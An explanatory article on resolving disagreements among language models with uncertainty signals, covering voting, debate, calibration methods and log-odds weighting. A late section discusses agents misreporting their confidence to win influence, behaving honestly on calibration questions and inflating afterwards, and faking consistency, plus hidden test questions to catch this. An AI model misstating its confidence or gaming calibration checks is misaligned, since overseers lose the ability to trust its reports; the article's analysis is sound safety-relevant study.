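# Using uncertainty signals to resolve disagreements among multiple language models

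## What does it mean for language models to disagree, and what is an uncertainty signal?

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, then picks one. Two models often answer the same question differently, and so does a single model asked twice. A system that consults several models therefore needs a rule for settling on one answer. Some rules use uncertainty signals, which are signs of how sure each model is. Engineers use these signals to weight the models' votes, steer a discussion among the models, or withhold an answer.

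The cancer drug sotorasib targets KRAS G12C, a mutant form of a protein that drives some tumours. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model that, when asked for the drug's target under identical instructions, sometimes answers G12C and sometimes G12D, a different mutation. Suppose a hospital's software puts the question to three models, and two answer G12D and one answers G12C. A majority vote would pick the wrong mutation. If the software had access to probabilities showing that the two models in the majority had only slightly favoured G12D over G12C, while the third had put nearly all its probability on G12C, it would have some reason to choose the third model's answer. It might also share each model's reasons with the others, or pass the question to a pharmacist.

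Researchers call each model in such a group an agent, even if it is a copy of another model in the group. An uncertainty signal is any measurable quantity that helps estimate how likely an agent's answer is to be wrong. When the signal is reversed so that a higher number means a surer answer, it is called a confidence. For many signals, a confidence of 0.9 does not mean the answer has a 90% chance of being right.

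### Why the answers differ

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, lay out what happens at each step. The model computes a raw score $z_i$ for every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

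A component called the decoder then selects a token, often by a random draw weighted by the probabilities. A high temperature setting, $T$, evens out the probabilities, and a low one concentrates them on the most likely token. At temperature zero, the decoder always takes the most likely token. Each selected token becomes part of the context for the next, so one different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even a 20-token continuation has about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible forms.

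In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every new sample when answering a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. This is an extreme case, because the researchers picked a question whose variance was among the highest in the dataset.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most but not all of this variation, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) attributes the rest to rounding. Computers round when they add decimal numbers, so the order of addition affects the last digit of the sum, and servers that process many requests together change that order with the batch size. A difference in the last digit can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores. According to measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), these effects barely change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but matter for those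 between 0.2 and 0.8. Any confidence score computed from token probabilities is therefore least stable when no single token dominates.

Different models can disagree even when sampling randomness is removed. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two standard tests: MMLU-Pro, with 12,032 multiple-choice questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA, with 448 expert-level science questions. All models received the same prompts and used deterministic decoding, which rules out sampling as the cause of disagreement. Among models with more than 60% accuracy, any two gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the MMLU-Pro questions and between 17% and 32% of the GPQA questions. Similar scores had hidden these disagreements, since two models that each get 70% right might agree on every question or differ on as many as 60% of them. At 95% accuracy each, they can differ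 on at most 10%. Yang and Wang attribute the differences to how each model represents and reasons about information. This matters for resolving disagreements because a second model can supply a right answer that the first would never produce, however often it ran.

### Voting and debating

The plainest way to settle the matter is a majority vote: choose the answer that most agents gave, each vote counting the same. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, applied the idea to repeated answers from one model and called it self-consistency. They prompted the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, sampled $m$ such outputs, set the reasoning aside, and chose

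$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a],$$

the answer that turns up most often among the $m$ final answers. Their hypothesis was that sound reasoning can take many routes to the same answer, whereas faulty reasoning tends to end in different places. With 40 samples per question, PaLM-540B, a Google model of 2022, scored 74.4% on the grade-school word problems of the GSM8K test. A single answer at temperature zero scored 56.5%.

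Suppose three agents each have a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they err independently. A majority vote is then right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784, and more such voters push the figure towards 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even for an agent that is right only 30% of the time, provided that its wrong answers are scattered. If seven wrong answers each come up 10% of the time, the right answer will get the most votes given enough samples. But if the remaining 70% all falls on one wrong answer, a vote among three is right only 21.6% of the time, and extra samples lower that figure. Self-consistency finds the model's most probable answer, which may not be correct.

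Voting also leaves out the reasoning behind the answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, describe a protocol that uses it. Each agent first answers alone. The system then adds the other agents' answers and reasoning to each agent's prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this for one or more rounds. In one of their examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guesses and answers 225 gems. The other works out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and answers 595. After reading this, the first agent corrects the rubies but gets the emeralds wrong and answers 560. A round later it also answers 595. The agents in these experiments almost always converged in this way. When agents still disagree after the last round, *DebUnc* (Yoffe, Amayuelas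 and Wang, 2024) takes a majority vote on their final answers.

Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of gpt-3.5-turbo, the ChatGPT model of early 2023, over two rounds of debate. On arithmetic expressions with six numbers, debate reached 81.8% accuracy, against 69.0% for a majority vote and 67.0% for one agent. On 100 GSM8K problems, debate reached 85%, voting 81% and one agent 77%, but debate's lead over voting was within the margins of error. A two-round debate also generates at least twice as many answers as a vote among the same agents. In some cases, though, the group reached the right answer after every agent had begun with a wrong one, which is impossible with a vote.

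In the same experiments, the researchers described the agents as "agreeable", and the agents sometimes settled on a wrong answer and then affirmed it with full confidence. Later work on confidence tries to fix this weakness. Prompts that made agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers, which suggests that some of them had been giving way too easily.

Debate has an older and different meaning in AI safety. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems whose work they cannot check directly. Two agents take turns making short statements, and a human judge (or a model trained to stand in for one) decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards only the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. An agent that switches to a new argument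 has conceded. In the method of Du and colleagues, no judge picks a winner, and agents are meant to change their answers after reading better ones.

### Three families of signal

Neither the plain vote nor the basic debate measures how sure each agent is. Yoffe and colleagues sort uncertainty signals into three families by source: the probabilities of the tokens, the model's own statement of its confidence, and the agreement among repeated answers. The more recent *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) uses the same three families.

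**Token-probability confidence** uses numbers that the model computes anyway. One common version starts from entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For the token at position $t$, with vocabulary $V$, it is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v).$$

This is zero when one token has all the probability and largest when every token is equally likely. Mean token entropy is the average of $H_t$ over the whole answer. Suppose a model has written "G12" and gives C a probability of 0.55 and D 0.45 as the next token. The entropy at that point is 0.69; with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, it would be 0.10. But averaging can hide uncertainty about an important token. If this letter is in a 20-token sentence and the other 19 tokens are certain, the mean entropy is only 0.03. Yoffe and colleagues therefore also tried TokenSAR, which gives more weight to tokens that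 contribute more to the meaning.

Another version looks only at the tokens that the model actually produced. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the product shrinks with every token: at 0.9 per token, an answer of 3 tokens gets 0.73 and an answer of 20 tokens gets 0.12. Length-normalised sequence probability replaces the product with a geometric mean over the $K$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_K$ of the answer to question $x$:

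$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log P(t_k \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})\right)$$

Now both answers get 0.9. When Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes on GSM8K by the raw product, accuracy was 59.9%; with the normalised version, it was 74.1%. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that normalisation has little theoretical support. It amounts to assuming that long answers are, on average, no less certain than short ones.

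**Stated confidence** is the confidence a model reports when asked, so the system doesn't need access to token probabilities, which some companies do not reveal. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used a prompt that begins "Provide your best guess and the probability that it is correct" and requests a number between 0.0 and 1.0 with no further comment. An agent might reply with G12C and 0.85. In other versions, they asked for several guesses with a probability for each, or for a phrase such as "almost certain", which they converted into a number using a survey of 123 people. The model generates the stated figure as text, so it need not match the token probabilities or the model's record of correct answers. Du and colleagues got high figures for every answer when they asked their agents directly. In a method that combines asking with token probabilities, the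 system shows the model its proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the reply "True" as the confidence.

**Consistency-based confidence** comes from asking the same model the same question several times. In its simplest form, it is the share of samples that agree with the most common answer, so if eight out of ten runs give G12C, the confidence is 0.8. Self-consistency produces this number as a by-product of its vote. The hard part is deciding which answers agree, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

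Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to deal with this. They sample several answers and group those that mean the same. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a smaller language model, trained to recognise implication, makes the comparison. They then add up the probabilities of the answers $s$ in each group $c$ and compute the entropy over groups:

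$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\log P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

In their example, a model must name the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 whether computed over strings or over meanings. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings drops to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing.

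When token probabilities are unavailable, Farquhar and colleagues use each group's share of the samples, and they find that this discrete version performs about as well. Their main experiments drew ten samples per question, so the method takes several times as much computation as using token probabilities from a single answer. The grouping can also be wrong. In one case it separated answers that gave only the year, 1998, from answers that gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and so marked a correct answer as doubtful. More fundamentally, all methods that rely on repeated sampling miss mistakes that a model makes on every run, because its answers are consistent.

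### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be good in two separate ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as $\Pr(Y = 1 \mid c = p) = p$, where $c$ is the confidence and $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For example, 80% of answers with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

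Suppose an agent answers ten questions and gets six right. Signal A assigns 0.60 to every answer, which makes it perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal B assigns 0.95 to each right answer and 0.85 to each wrong one. A cut-off at 0.90 separates all the right answers from the wrong ones, but Signal B is badly calibrated, because none of the answers it scores at 0.85 are right.

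Researchers summarise these properties with a few standard measures. To compute expected calibration error, they sort answers into bins by confidence and average the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome $Y$. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is the average accuracy on the remaining answers as a system drops its least confident answers one by one.

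| Signal | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Expected calibration error (lower is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Area under accuracy-rejection curve (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.89 |

A signal can thus have a calibration error of zero and still be useless. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and always reports 50% confidence. The error also depends on the choice of bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change the ranking of methods. Signal B's error is 0.37 with bins of width 0.1 but 0.31 with bins of width 0.2. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. In this example, it is slightly better for the signal that does not separate them.

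Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. An engineer can use questions with known answers to learn a map from old values to new ones. Mapping 0.95 to 1 and 0.85 to 0 makes signal B perfect. Remapping can't improve signal A, because it has only one value.

The property a system needs depends on how it uses the number. A single agent deciding when to give no answer needs discrimination, because it only has to identify which of its answers to drop. Comparing agents also requires their numbers to be on a comparable scale. Suppose a second agent, like the agent with signal B, ranks its own answers perfectly, but on a lower scale, with 0.70 when it is right and 0.50 when it is wrong. When the second agent is right and the agent with signal B is wrong, a rule that follows the higher number picks the wrong answer, because 0.85 is higher than 0.70.

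## How well does a model's confidence track whether it is right?

Current models' confidence scores usually rank right answers above wrong ones better than chance, but they tend to be too high. The amount of overconfidence depends on the model, the subject and the difficulty of the questions. This is a particular problem for a group of agents, because a system that compares raw scores will tend to follow the most overconfident agent.

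*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) summarises the early findings. Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that the token probabilities of newly pretrained models matched their accuracy fairly well. Later work found that the match weakens after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers people prefer. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that the confidence models state in their answers tracked accuracy better than token probabilities did on factual questions. The same year, Xiong and colleagues compared ways of asking models for their confidence and found modest gains and persistent overconfidence.

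### Stated confidence in recent models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions, following a preregistered analysis plan. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the American law school entrance exam, and underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. Psychologists have long known this hard-easy effect in people. One explanation is that confidence is a noisy guide to accuracy, so it changes too little as questions get harder or easier.

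To vary only the difficulty of the question, researchers asked 11 models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. Each model also gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, which the researchers compared with the real probability from American life tables. For the one-year margin, the models gave an average probability of 34.2%, when the real figure was 9.6%. The five reasoning models, which included OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, had an average calibration error of 0.037 on this test, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

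Commercial models also differ widely. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished four-option questions to 15 of them and computed Brier scores, where lower is better, from their stated confidence. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about as well as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. A perfectly calibrated agent can score as high as 0.25, so a score above 0.1875 does not by itself prove bad calibration. Flash-Lite's score is above 0.25, so its confidence must have been badly calibrated.

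More capable models are not reliably better calibrated. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports expected calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3 when filling gaps in proofs, although Gemini 3 had the second-best results on the task. GPT-5.2 was almost perfectly calibrated at its highest confidence level, with an error of 0.008.

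The gap between ranking and calibration is widest in a study of unsolved mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its mean stated chance on the 87 that survived an audit was 61.7%, but it settled only nine (10.3%). Yet a randomly chosen success had a higher stated chance than a randomly chosen failure about 71% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model settled 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least 75%, and 5 of the other 70. Its stated chances would have helped someone decide which problems to try first, but they were far too high to take literally. Nine successes allow only a rough estimate, and the model made these forecasts before attempting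 the problems, so they were not judgements of finished answers.

### Stated confidence and token probabilities often disagree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's stated confidence simply reflects its internal probabilities. The study used 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most of them with 3 to 14 billion parameters. In eight classification tasks, each model chose an option and stated a confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared the stated confidence with the probability the model had given to the chosen option, relative to the other permitted options. For two tasks with free-form answers, they replaced that probability with semantic entropy over five samples.

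When both signals were averaged within each combination of model, task and prompt, the correlation between them was 0.48. (A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship.) On individual questions, the mean correlation was only 0.135. The second figure is the relevant one here because a system that weights votes or withholds answers does so question by question.

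Much of the weakness in the correlation between stated confidence and token probability comes from how little the two vary. Instruction-tuned models often put nearly all their probability on one option and also state confidences near the top of the scale. Their stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.287, compared with 0.191 for the untuned versions. When stated scores were more spread out, their ranking matched that of the token probabilities better, but the gap between the two values was also larger. Newer versions did not always improve, as the correlation fell from 0.340 in Qwen2.5 to 0.218 in Qwen3, and the stated scores of the 14-billion-parameter base model became more tightly bunched.

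Agreement between the two signals also doesn't prove that an answer is right. In Ruin Names, a task where the model must spot the funny misspelling of an artist's or film's name, accuracy was low but the signals agreed well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both signals may reflect how familiar the name looks.

Irrelevant text before the question, whether praise, criticism or nonsense, also raised the model's stated confidence and weakened its link to the token probabilities. Instructing the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer did not significantly help. Agents in a debate often praise and criticize one another, so the same thing could happen there.

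Zhang and colleagues then tried weighting votes by stated confidence, using a different model, OpenAI's small gpt-4.1-nano. They sampled 16 outputs per question on the eight classification tasks and added up the stated confidence for each answer. If nine outputs choose one answer with a confidence of 5 each and seven choose another with a confidence of 8 each, the minority answer wins by 56 to 45.

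| What the prompt asked for | Weight of each vote | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 73.1% |
| Answer and one of three confidence phrases | 3, 2 or 1 | 75.3% |
| Answer and a score from 0 to 10 | The score | 78.3% |

The five-point gain suggests that the scores helped identify which samples to trust. But the plain vote used a prompt that did not ask for confidence, so the prompt wording could explain part of the difference. Asking for confidence did not change accuracy in the 30 open models, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out for gpt-4.1-nano. A cleaner test would count the same 16 scored answers twice, once with the weights and once without. All 16 votes also came from one model, so the experiment does not test whether two models use the scale in the same way.

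### Confidence during a debate

Confidence measured on a first answer may not track correctness in the same way once agents start arguing. Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates on six policy motions, using ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Each model gave three speeches for an assigned side and, after each one, privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' bets should average about 50.

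| Setting | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 |
| Copies of one model, told that the odds are exactly 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended with a confidence of 75 or higher. By then each had read most of the other's case, which should have lowered the confidence of at least one of them. A prompt asking models to think through why the opponent could win reduced the rise in confidence to about three points.

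The agents bet on winning in an assigned role, whereas agents answering a factual question may switch sides, so the drift may differ in size for them. The direction of the drift fits what Du and colleagues saw when their agents settled on a wrong answer and affirmed it. Lin and colleagues found a related problem in single agents carrying out tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently outperform a baseline that used only the step number, and averaging over all steps hid overconfidence in the late ones. Engineers should therefore check calibration separately for each round of a debate.

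*The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok et al., 2026) examined token probabilities in debates about how to score school essays. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, the Constructor, argued for a score range, and another, the Auditor, looked for faults in that argument. GPT-5-mini judged their reasoning on instruction following, justification and use of evidence. It also flagged critical failures, such as invented evidence. The average token probability started high, dropped within the first 50 tokens, levelled off, and varied widely after about token 550. On the level stretch, the Constructor's average was about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's.

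The Constructor's confidence was also more informative than the Auditor's. Its mean correlation with the judge's ratings was 0.335, against 0.177 for the Auditor, and it detected critical failures with an AUROC of 0.804, against 0.634. These figures are optimistic because the researchers tried many summaries of the token probabilities and reported the strongest for each role. They measured reasoning quality as rated by another model, and have no results yet on whether confidence predicted a correct final answer. The difference between roles still matters for system design. If an Auditor's tokens are less probable simply because criticism can go in more directions than support, then comparing raw token probabilities will favour the Constructor, even when both agents are the same model.

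### When 80% from one model means 60% from another

A rule that picks the answer with the highest stated confidence will choose an agent that is right 60% of the time when it states 80% over one that is right 80% of the time when it states 70%. A vote weighted by confidence gives the more confident agent more weight on every question. More cautious agents lose influence because they report their uncertainty more accurately.

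Recent commercial models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked models 41 questions about a synthetic folder of financial documents, three times each. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol stated confidence of 90 or more on all 123 answers, with a mean of 98.5, and was right on 82.9%. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated 90 or more on 97 answers, with a mean of 94.5, and was right on 94.8% of those. If the two disagreed and stated 98 and 94, picking the more confident model would select GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Fable 5 has the better record at 90 or above. The sample is small, and Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers over their wording, so part of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence and accuracy may be grading error.

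Token probabilities have no common scale across models. *Semantic Agreement Enables Efficient Open-Ended LLM Cascades* (Soiffer, Kolawole and Smith, 2025) found that particular models dominated a mixed group when raw token confidence was compared, because the typical probability of a token varies from model to model. Consistency-based confidence always runs from 0 to 1, but a higher sampling temperature lowers it, so confidence scores from agents sampled at different temperatures are not comparable.

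Soiffer and colleagues avoided the scale problem by measuring how closely different models' answers agree in meaning, which doesn't require confidence scores. They used this agreement to decide when a group of small models should pass a question to a 70-billion-parameter model. Agreement worked better than token probabilities on reading comprehension, summarisation and translation, but slightly worse on trivia questions without a source text.

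Confidence scores can sometimes be useful without calibration. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) compared 34 confidence measures across 24 groups of models that read both images and text. Using simple, uncalibrated token-based measures to choose among the models could often beat the best single model in the group. But the best measure changed with the dataset, the group and the wording of the prompt, and a poor combination did worse than the best single model. Choosing a measure therefore requires test questions from the intended use, as calibration does.

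### Rescaling each model separately

Calibration methods learn a map from an agent's raw confidence $s$ to an estimated probability of being right, $q$. Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, used three of them. **Platt scaling** fits a logistic curve with two parameters:

$$q = \sigma(As + B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

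**Histogram binning** sorts past answers into bins by confidence and replaces each confidence with the share of right answers in its bin. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ past answers, of which $k_b$ were right, then

$$q_b = \frac{k_b}{n_b}.$$

**Temperature scaling** works on the raw scores that the model gives to the possible tokens, so it requires access to them. It divides them by a temperature $T$, just as the decoder does when it samples, but here an engineer chooses $T$ after the fact to fit known answers. A $T$ above 1 makes the model less sure. With only two options, the effect is to divide the log-odds, the logarithm of $s/(1-s)$, by $T$:

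$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$$

The favoured option always stays at 50% or more, so temperature scaling cannot repair an agent that is wrong on most two-option questions.

**Beta calibration** has three parameters:

$$q = \sigma\big(a \ln s - b \ln(1 - s) + c\big)$$

Beta calibration can adjust low and high confidences by different amounts. With $a = b = 1$ and $c = 0$ it leaves every value unchanged, which is useful when the confidences are already well calibrated. Platt scaling on raw confidences between 0 and 1 can't do that, because no choice of $A$ and $B$ makes a logistic curve equal the identity function.

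Consider a two-option question on which a bold agent states 0.95 for one answer and a cautious agent 0.80 for the other. The parameters below are invented, but they are of the kind that fitting would produce if the bold agent had often been wrong and the cautious agent had usually been right. (For temperature scaling, the two numbers stand for token-probability confidences.)

| Method | Bold agent: fit | Bold agent: 0.95 becomes | Cautious agent: fit | Cautious agent: 0.80 becomes |
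|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | $A=4$, $B=-3$ | 0.69 | $A=6$, $B=-3$ | 0.86 |
| Histogram binning | 70 of 100 right | 0.70 | 86 of 100 right | 0.86 |
| Temperature scaling | $T=3.5$ | 0.70 | $T=0.75$ | 0.86 |
| Beta calibration | $a=0.5$, $b=0.3$, $c=0$ | 0.71 | $a=1$, $b=1.2$, $c=0.1$ | 0.86 |

Every method reverses which agent's answer the system chooses, but only when the agents are fitted separately. A single temperature of 3.5 for both gives 0.70 and 0.60, so the system still chooses the bold agent's answer. The order stays the same because both agents are rescaled with the same rising curve. For the same reason, rescaling one agent's confidence with a rising curve doesn't change the ranking of its own answers, only how they compare with another agent's.

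When two agents disagree, at most one is right, so 0.70 and 0.86 cannot both be correct probabilities because they add up to more than 1. Each number reflects the agent's accuracy on all questions, including easy ones on which every agent agrees, and disputed questions are usually harder. With enough data, an engineer could fit the maps on disputed questions only. Otherwise, the rescaled numbers are more reliable for choosing between the agents than for estimating how likely the chosen agent is to be right.

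All four methods require each agent to answer questions with known answers. Lin and Hooi set aside a random part of each dataset for this and fitted the maps to answers given before the debate. If confidence rises as agents argue, these maps will overstate the agents' accuracy in later rounds. Temperature scaling fits only one number, so it can work with fewer examples than histogram binning, which needs many in every bin. In Sánchez's data, Fable 5 was right on four of the five answers with a stated confidence between 60 and 79, but on only 13 of the 20 between 80 and 89. Binning would therefore give a stated 72 a higher chance of being right than a stated 86, almost certainly by chance. Even with 20 independent answers, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way.

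*IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which temperature scaling each model before combining them cut calibration error by 46%. Soiffer and colleagues tried to make confidence comparable across models without using labels. They recorded the mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$ of each model's token confidence on sample questions, then compared models by $(s - m)/d$, where $s$ is the model's confidence on the current question. This stops a model from winning merely because its confidence is usually high. However, it also gives every model the same average score, so a strong model gets no credit for being right more often than a weak one. Their groups that used token confidence did get much worse when they included a much weaker model, though this may also have other causes.

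The hard-easy effect is a reason to doubt that a calibration map fitted on one subject will work on another. A map fitted on law school puzzles would lower a model's confidence. Most of the same models were already underconfident on science trivia, so using the map there would lower their confidence further and make calibration worse. *Self-ensemble* (2025) also remarks that traditional calibration methods work less well when the data shift. None of this evidence measures how much accuracy a group loses by using maps fitted on a different subject. The loss may be small, because if a new topic inflates every agent's confidence by a similar amount, their ranking by confidence may stay the same even though the probabilities are wrong.

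### What closed models reveal

Any model that returns text can state a confidence, and anyone willing to pay for repeated answers can measure how consistent they are. Token probabilities are not always available. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested stated confidence partly because, they note, commercial services often restrict access to token probabilities. But both Keramati and colleagues and Lin and Hooi obtained them from GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, so developers have to check whether each model they plan to include provides them.

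Temperature scaling and token entropy require token probabilities, but the other three maps work on any numeric confidence score. A mixed group might use token probabilities from an open model and stated confidence from a closed one, if each has its own map. When a company updates the model behind its service, the map for that model may go out of date, and the developer has to collect labelled answers again.

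### If a model has reason to misstate its confidence

So far, inaccurate confidence has been an honest error. But an agent may also have something to gain from a false number. Suppose it believes that its answer is right with probability $p$ and reports $r$. Under the Brier score, its expected penalty is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $r = p$, so the honest report is the best one. Now suppose that the system follows the agent with the highest number, and that training rewards agents whose answers it follows. The best report is then 1, whatever the agent believes. The rule for settling disagreements would itself teach the agents to exaggerate.

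Prasad and Nguyen offer the closest evidence on whether models change the confidence they report when others can see it. When debaters could see each other's bets, the average opening bet was 63.5, not significantly different from the 64.1 average when bets were private. Where a model's private notes contained a numerical estimate, the bet did not match it in 20.4% of cases when bets were public and 17.6% when they were private. In some notes the model described the bet as a strategic choice. But only 40 to 50% of the notes contained a number, and the models were not rewarded for bluffing, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would do with a real incentive.

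Calibration can correct for an agent that consistently overstates its confidence. If an agent always states 100% and is right 70% of the time, calibration changes every report to 0.70, though the system still cannot tell that agent's right answers from its wrong ones. Calibration fails if an agent reports honestly on the calibration questions and inflates its confidence afterwards, because the correction assumes that the relation between reported confidence and accuracy has not changed. An operator could detect this by mixing questions with known answers into normal use, without making them recognisable to the agent, and continuing to score its reports. Token probabilities are harder to misstate in a single answer because the agent does not write them, although training can also push them towards 1. Consistency is easier to fake, since an agent that gives the same false answer every time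 gets a perfect consistency score.

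## How can a system pick an answer by confidence without a debate?

A system can collect an answer and a confidence from each model and combine them with a formula, without showing the models one another's work. Suppose model A is 90% sure of one answer to a two-option question, while models B and C are each 60% sure of the other. If the confidences are calibrated and the models err independently, A's answer has an 80% chance of being right. But a majority vote would pick B and C's answer, and so would adding up the confidences, by 1.2 to 0.9.

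### The best weight for a vote

The 80% comes from comparing how likely the three votes are in each case. If A's answer is right, A was right and the other two were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B and C's answer is right, the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The votes are four times as likely in the first case, so if the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds on A's answer are 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

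*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a study of how to choose the members of a group of language models, works through the general case. Call one option +1 and the other −1. Agent $i$ votes $h_i$ and is right with probability $p_i$. Because the agents err independently, their probabilities multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{P(+1 \mid \text{votes})}{P(-1 \mid \text{votes})} = \sum_i h_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

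The sum favours +1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative. The best weight for each vote is therefore the agent's log-odds, and under these assumptions no other rule is right more often. In the example, A's vote has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and B's and C's votes each have a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41, so A wins by ln 4 = 1.39.

The economists Nitzan and Paroush published the rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). Shapley and Grofman illustrate it in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984) with a group of five people, where two are right 90% of the time and three are right 60% of the time. Following one of the two best members gives 90.0% accuracy, a majority vote gives 87.7%, and a log-odds vote gives 92.7%. In the log-odds vote, the two best members decide the answer when they agree, and a majority of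 the other three decides it when they don't.

Many other weights would produce the same decisions in that group, so rough estimates of accuracy are often good enough. But sometimes a small change in accuracy matters. In a group of three with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the best rule is to always follow the 70% member. If the 55% member improves to 65%, the best rule becomes a majority vote.

Errors in confidence do the most damage near certainty, where the weight rises steeply. The weight is 2.2 at a confidence of 0.90, 4.6 at 0.99 and infinite at 1, so a system has to cap the confidence values it accepts. In Sánchez's test, GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 98.5%. On a two-option question, that would give it a weight of 4.2, and it would take 11 agents at 60% confidence to outvote it. A weight based on its actual accuracy of 82.9% would be 1.6, and four of those agents could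 outvote it.

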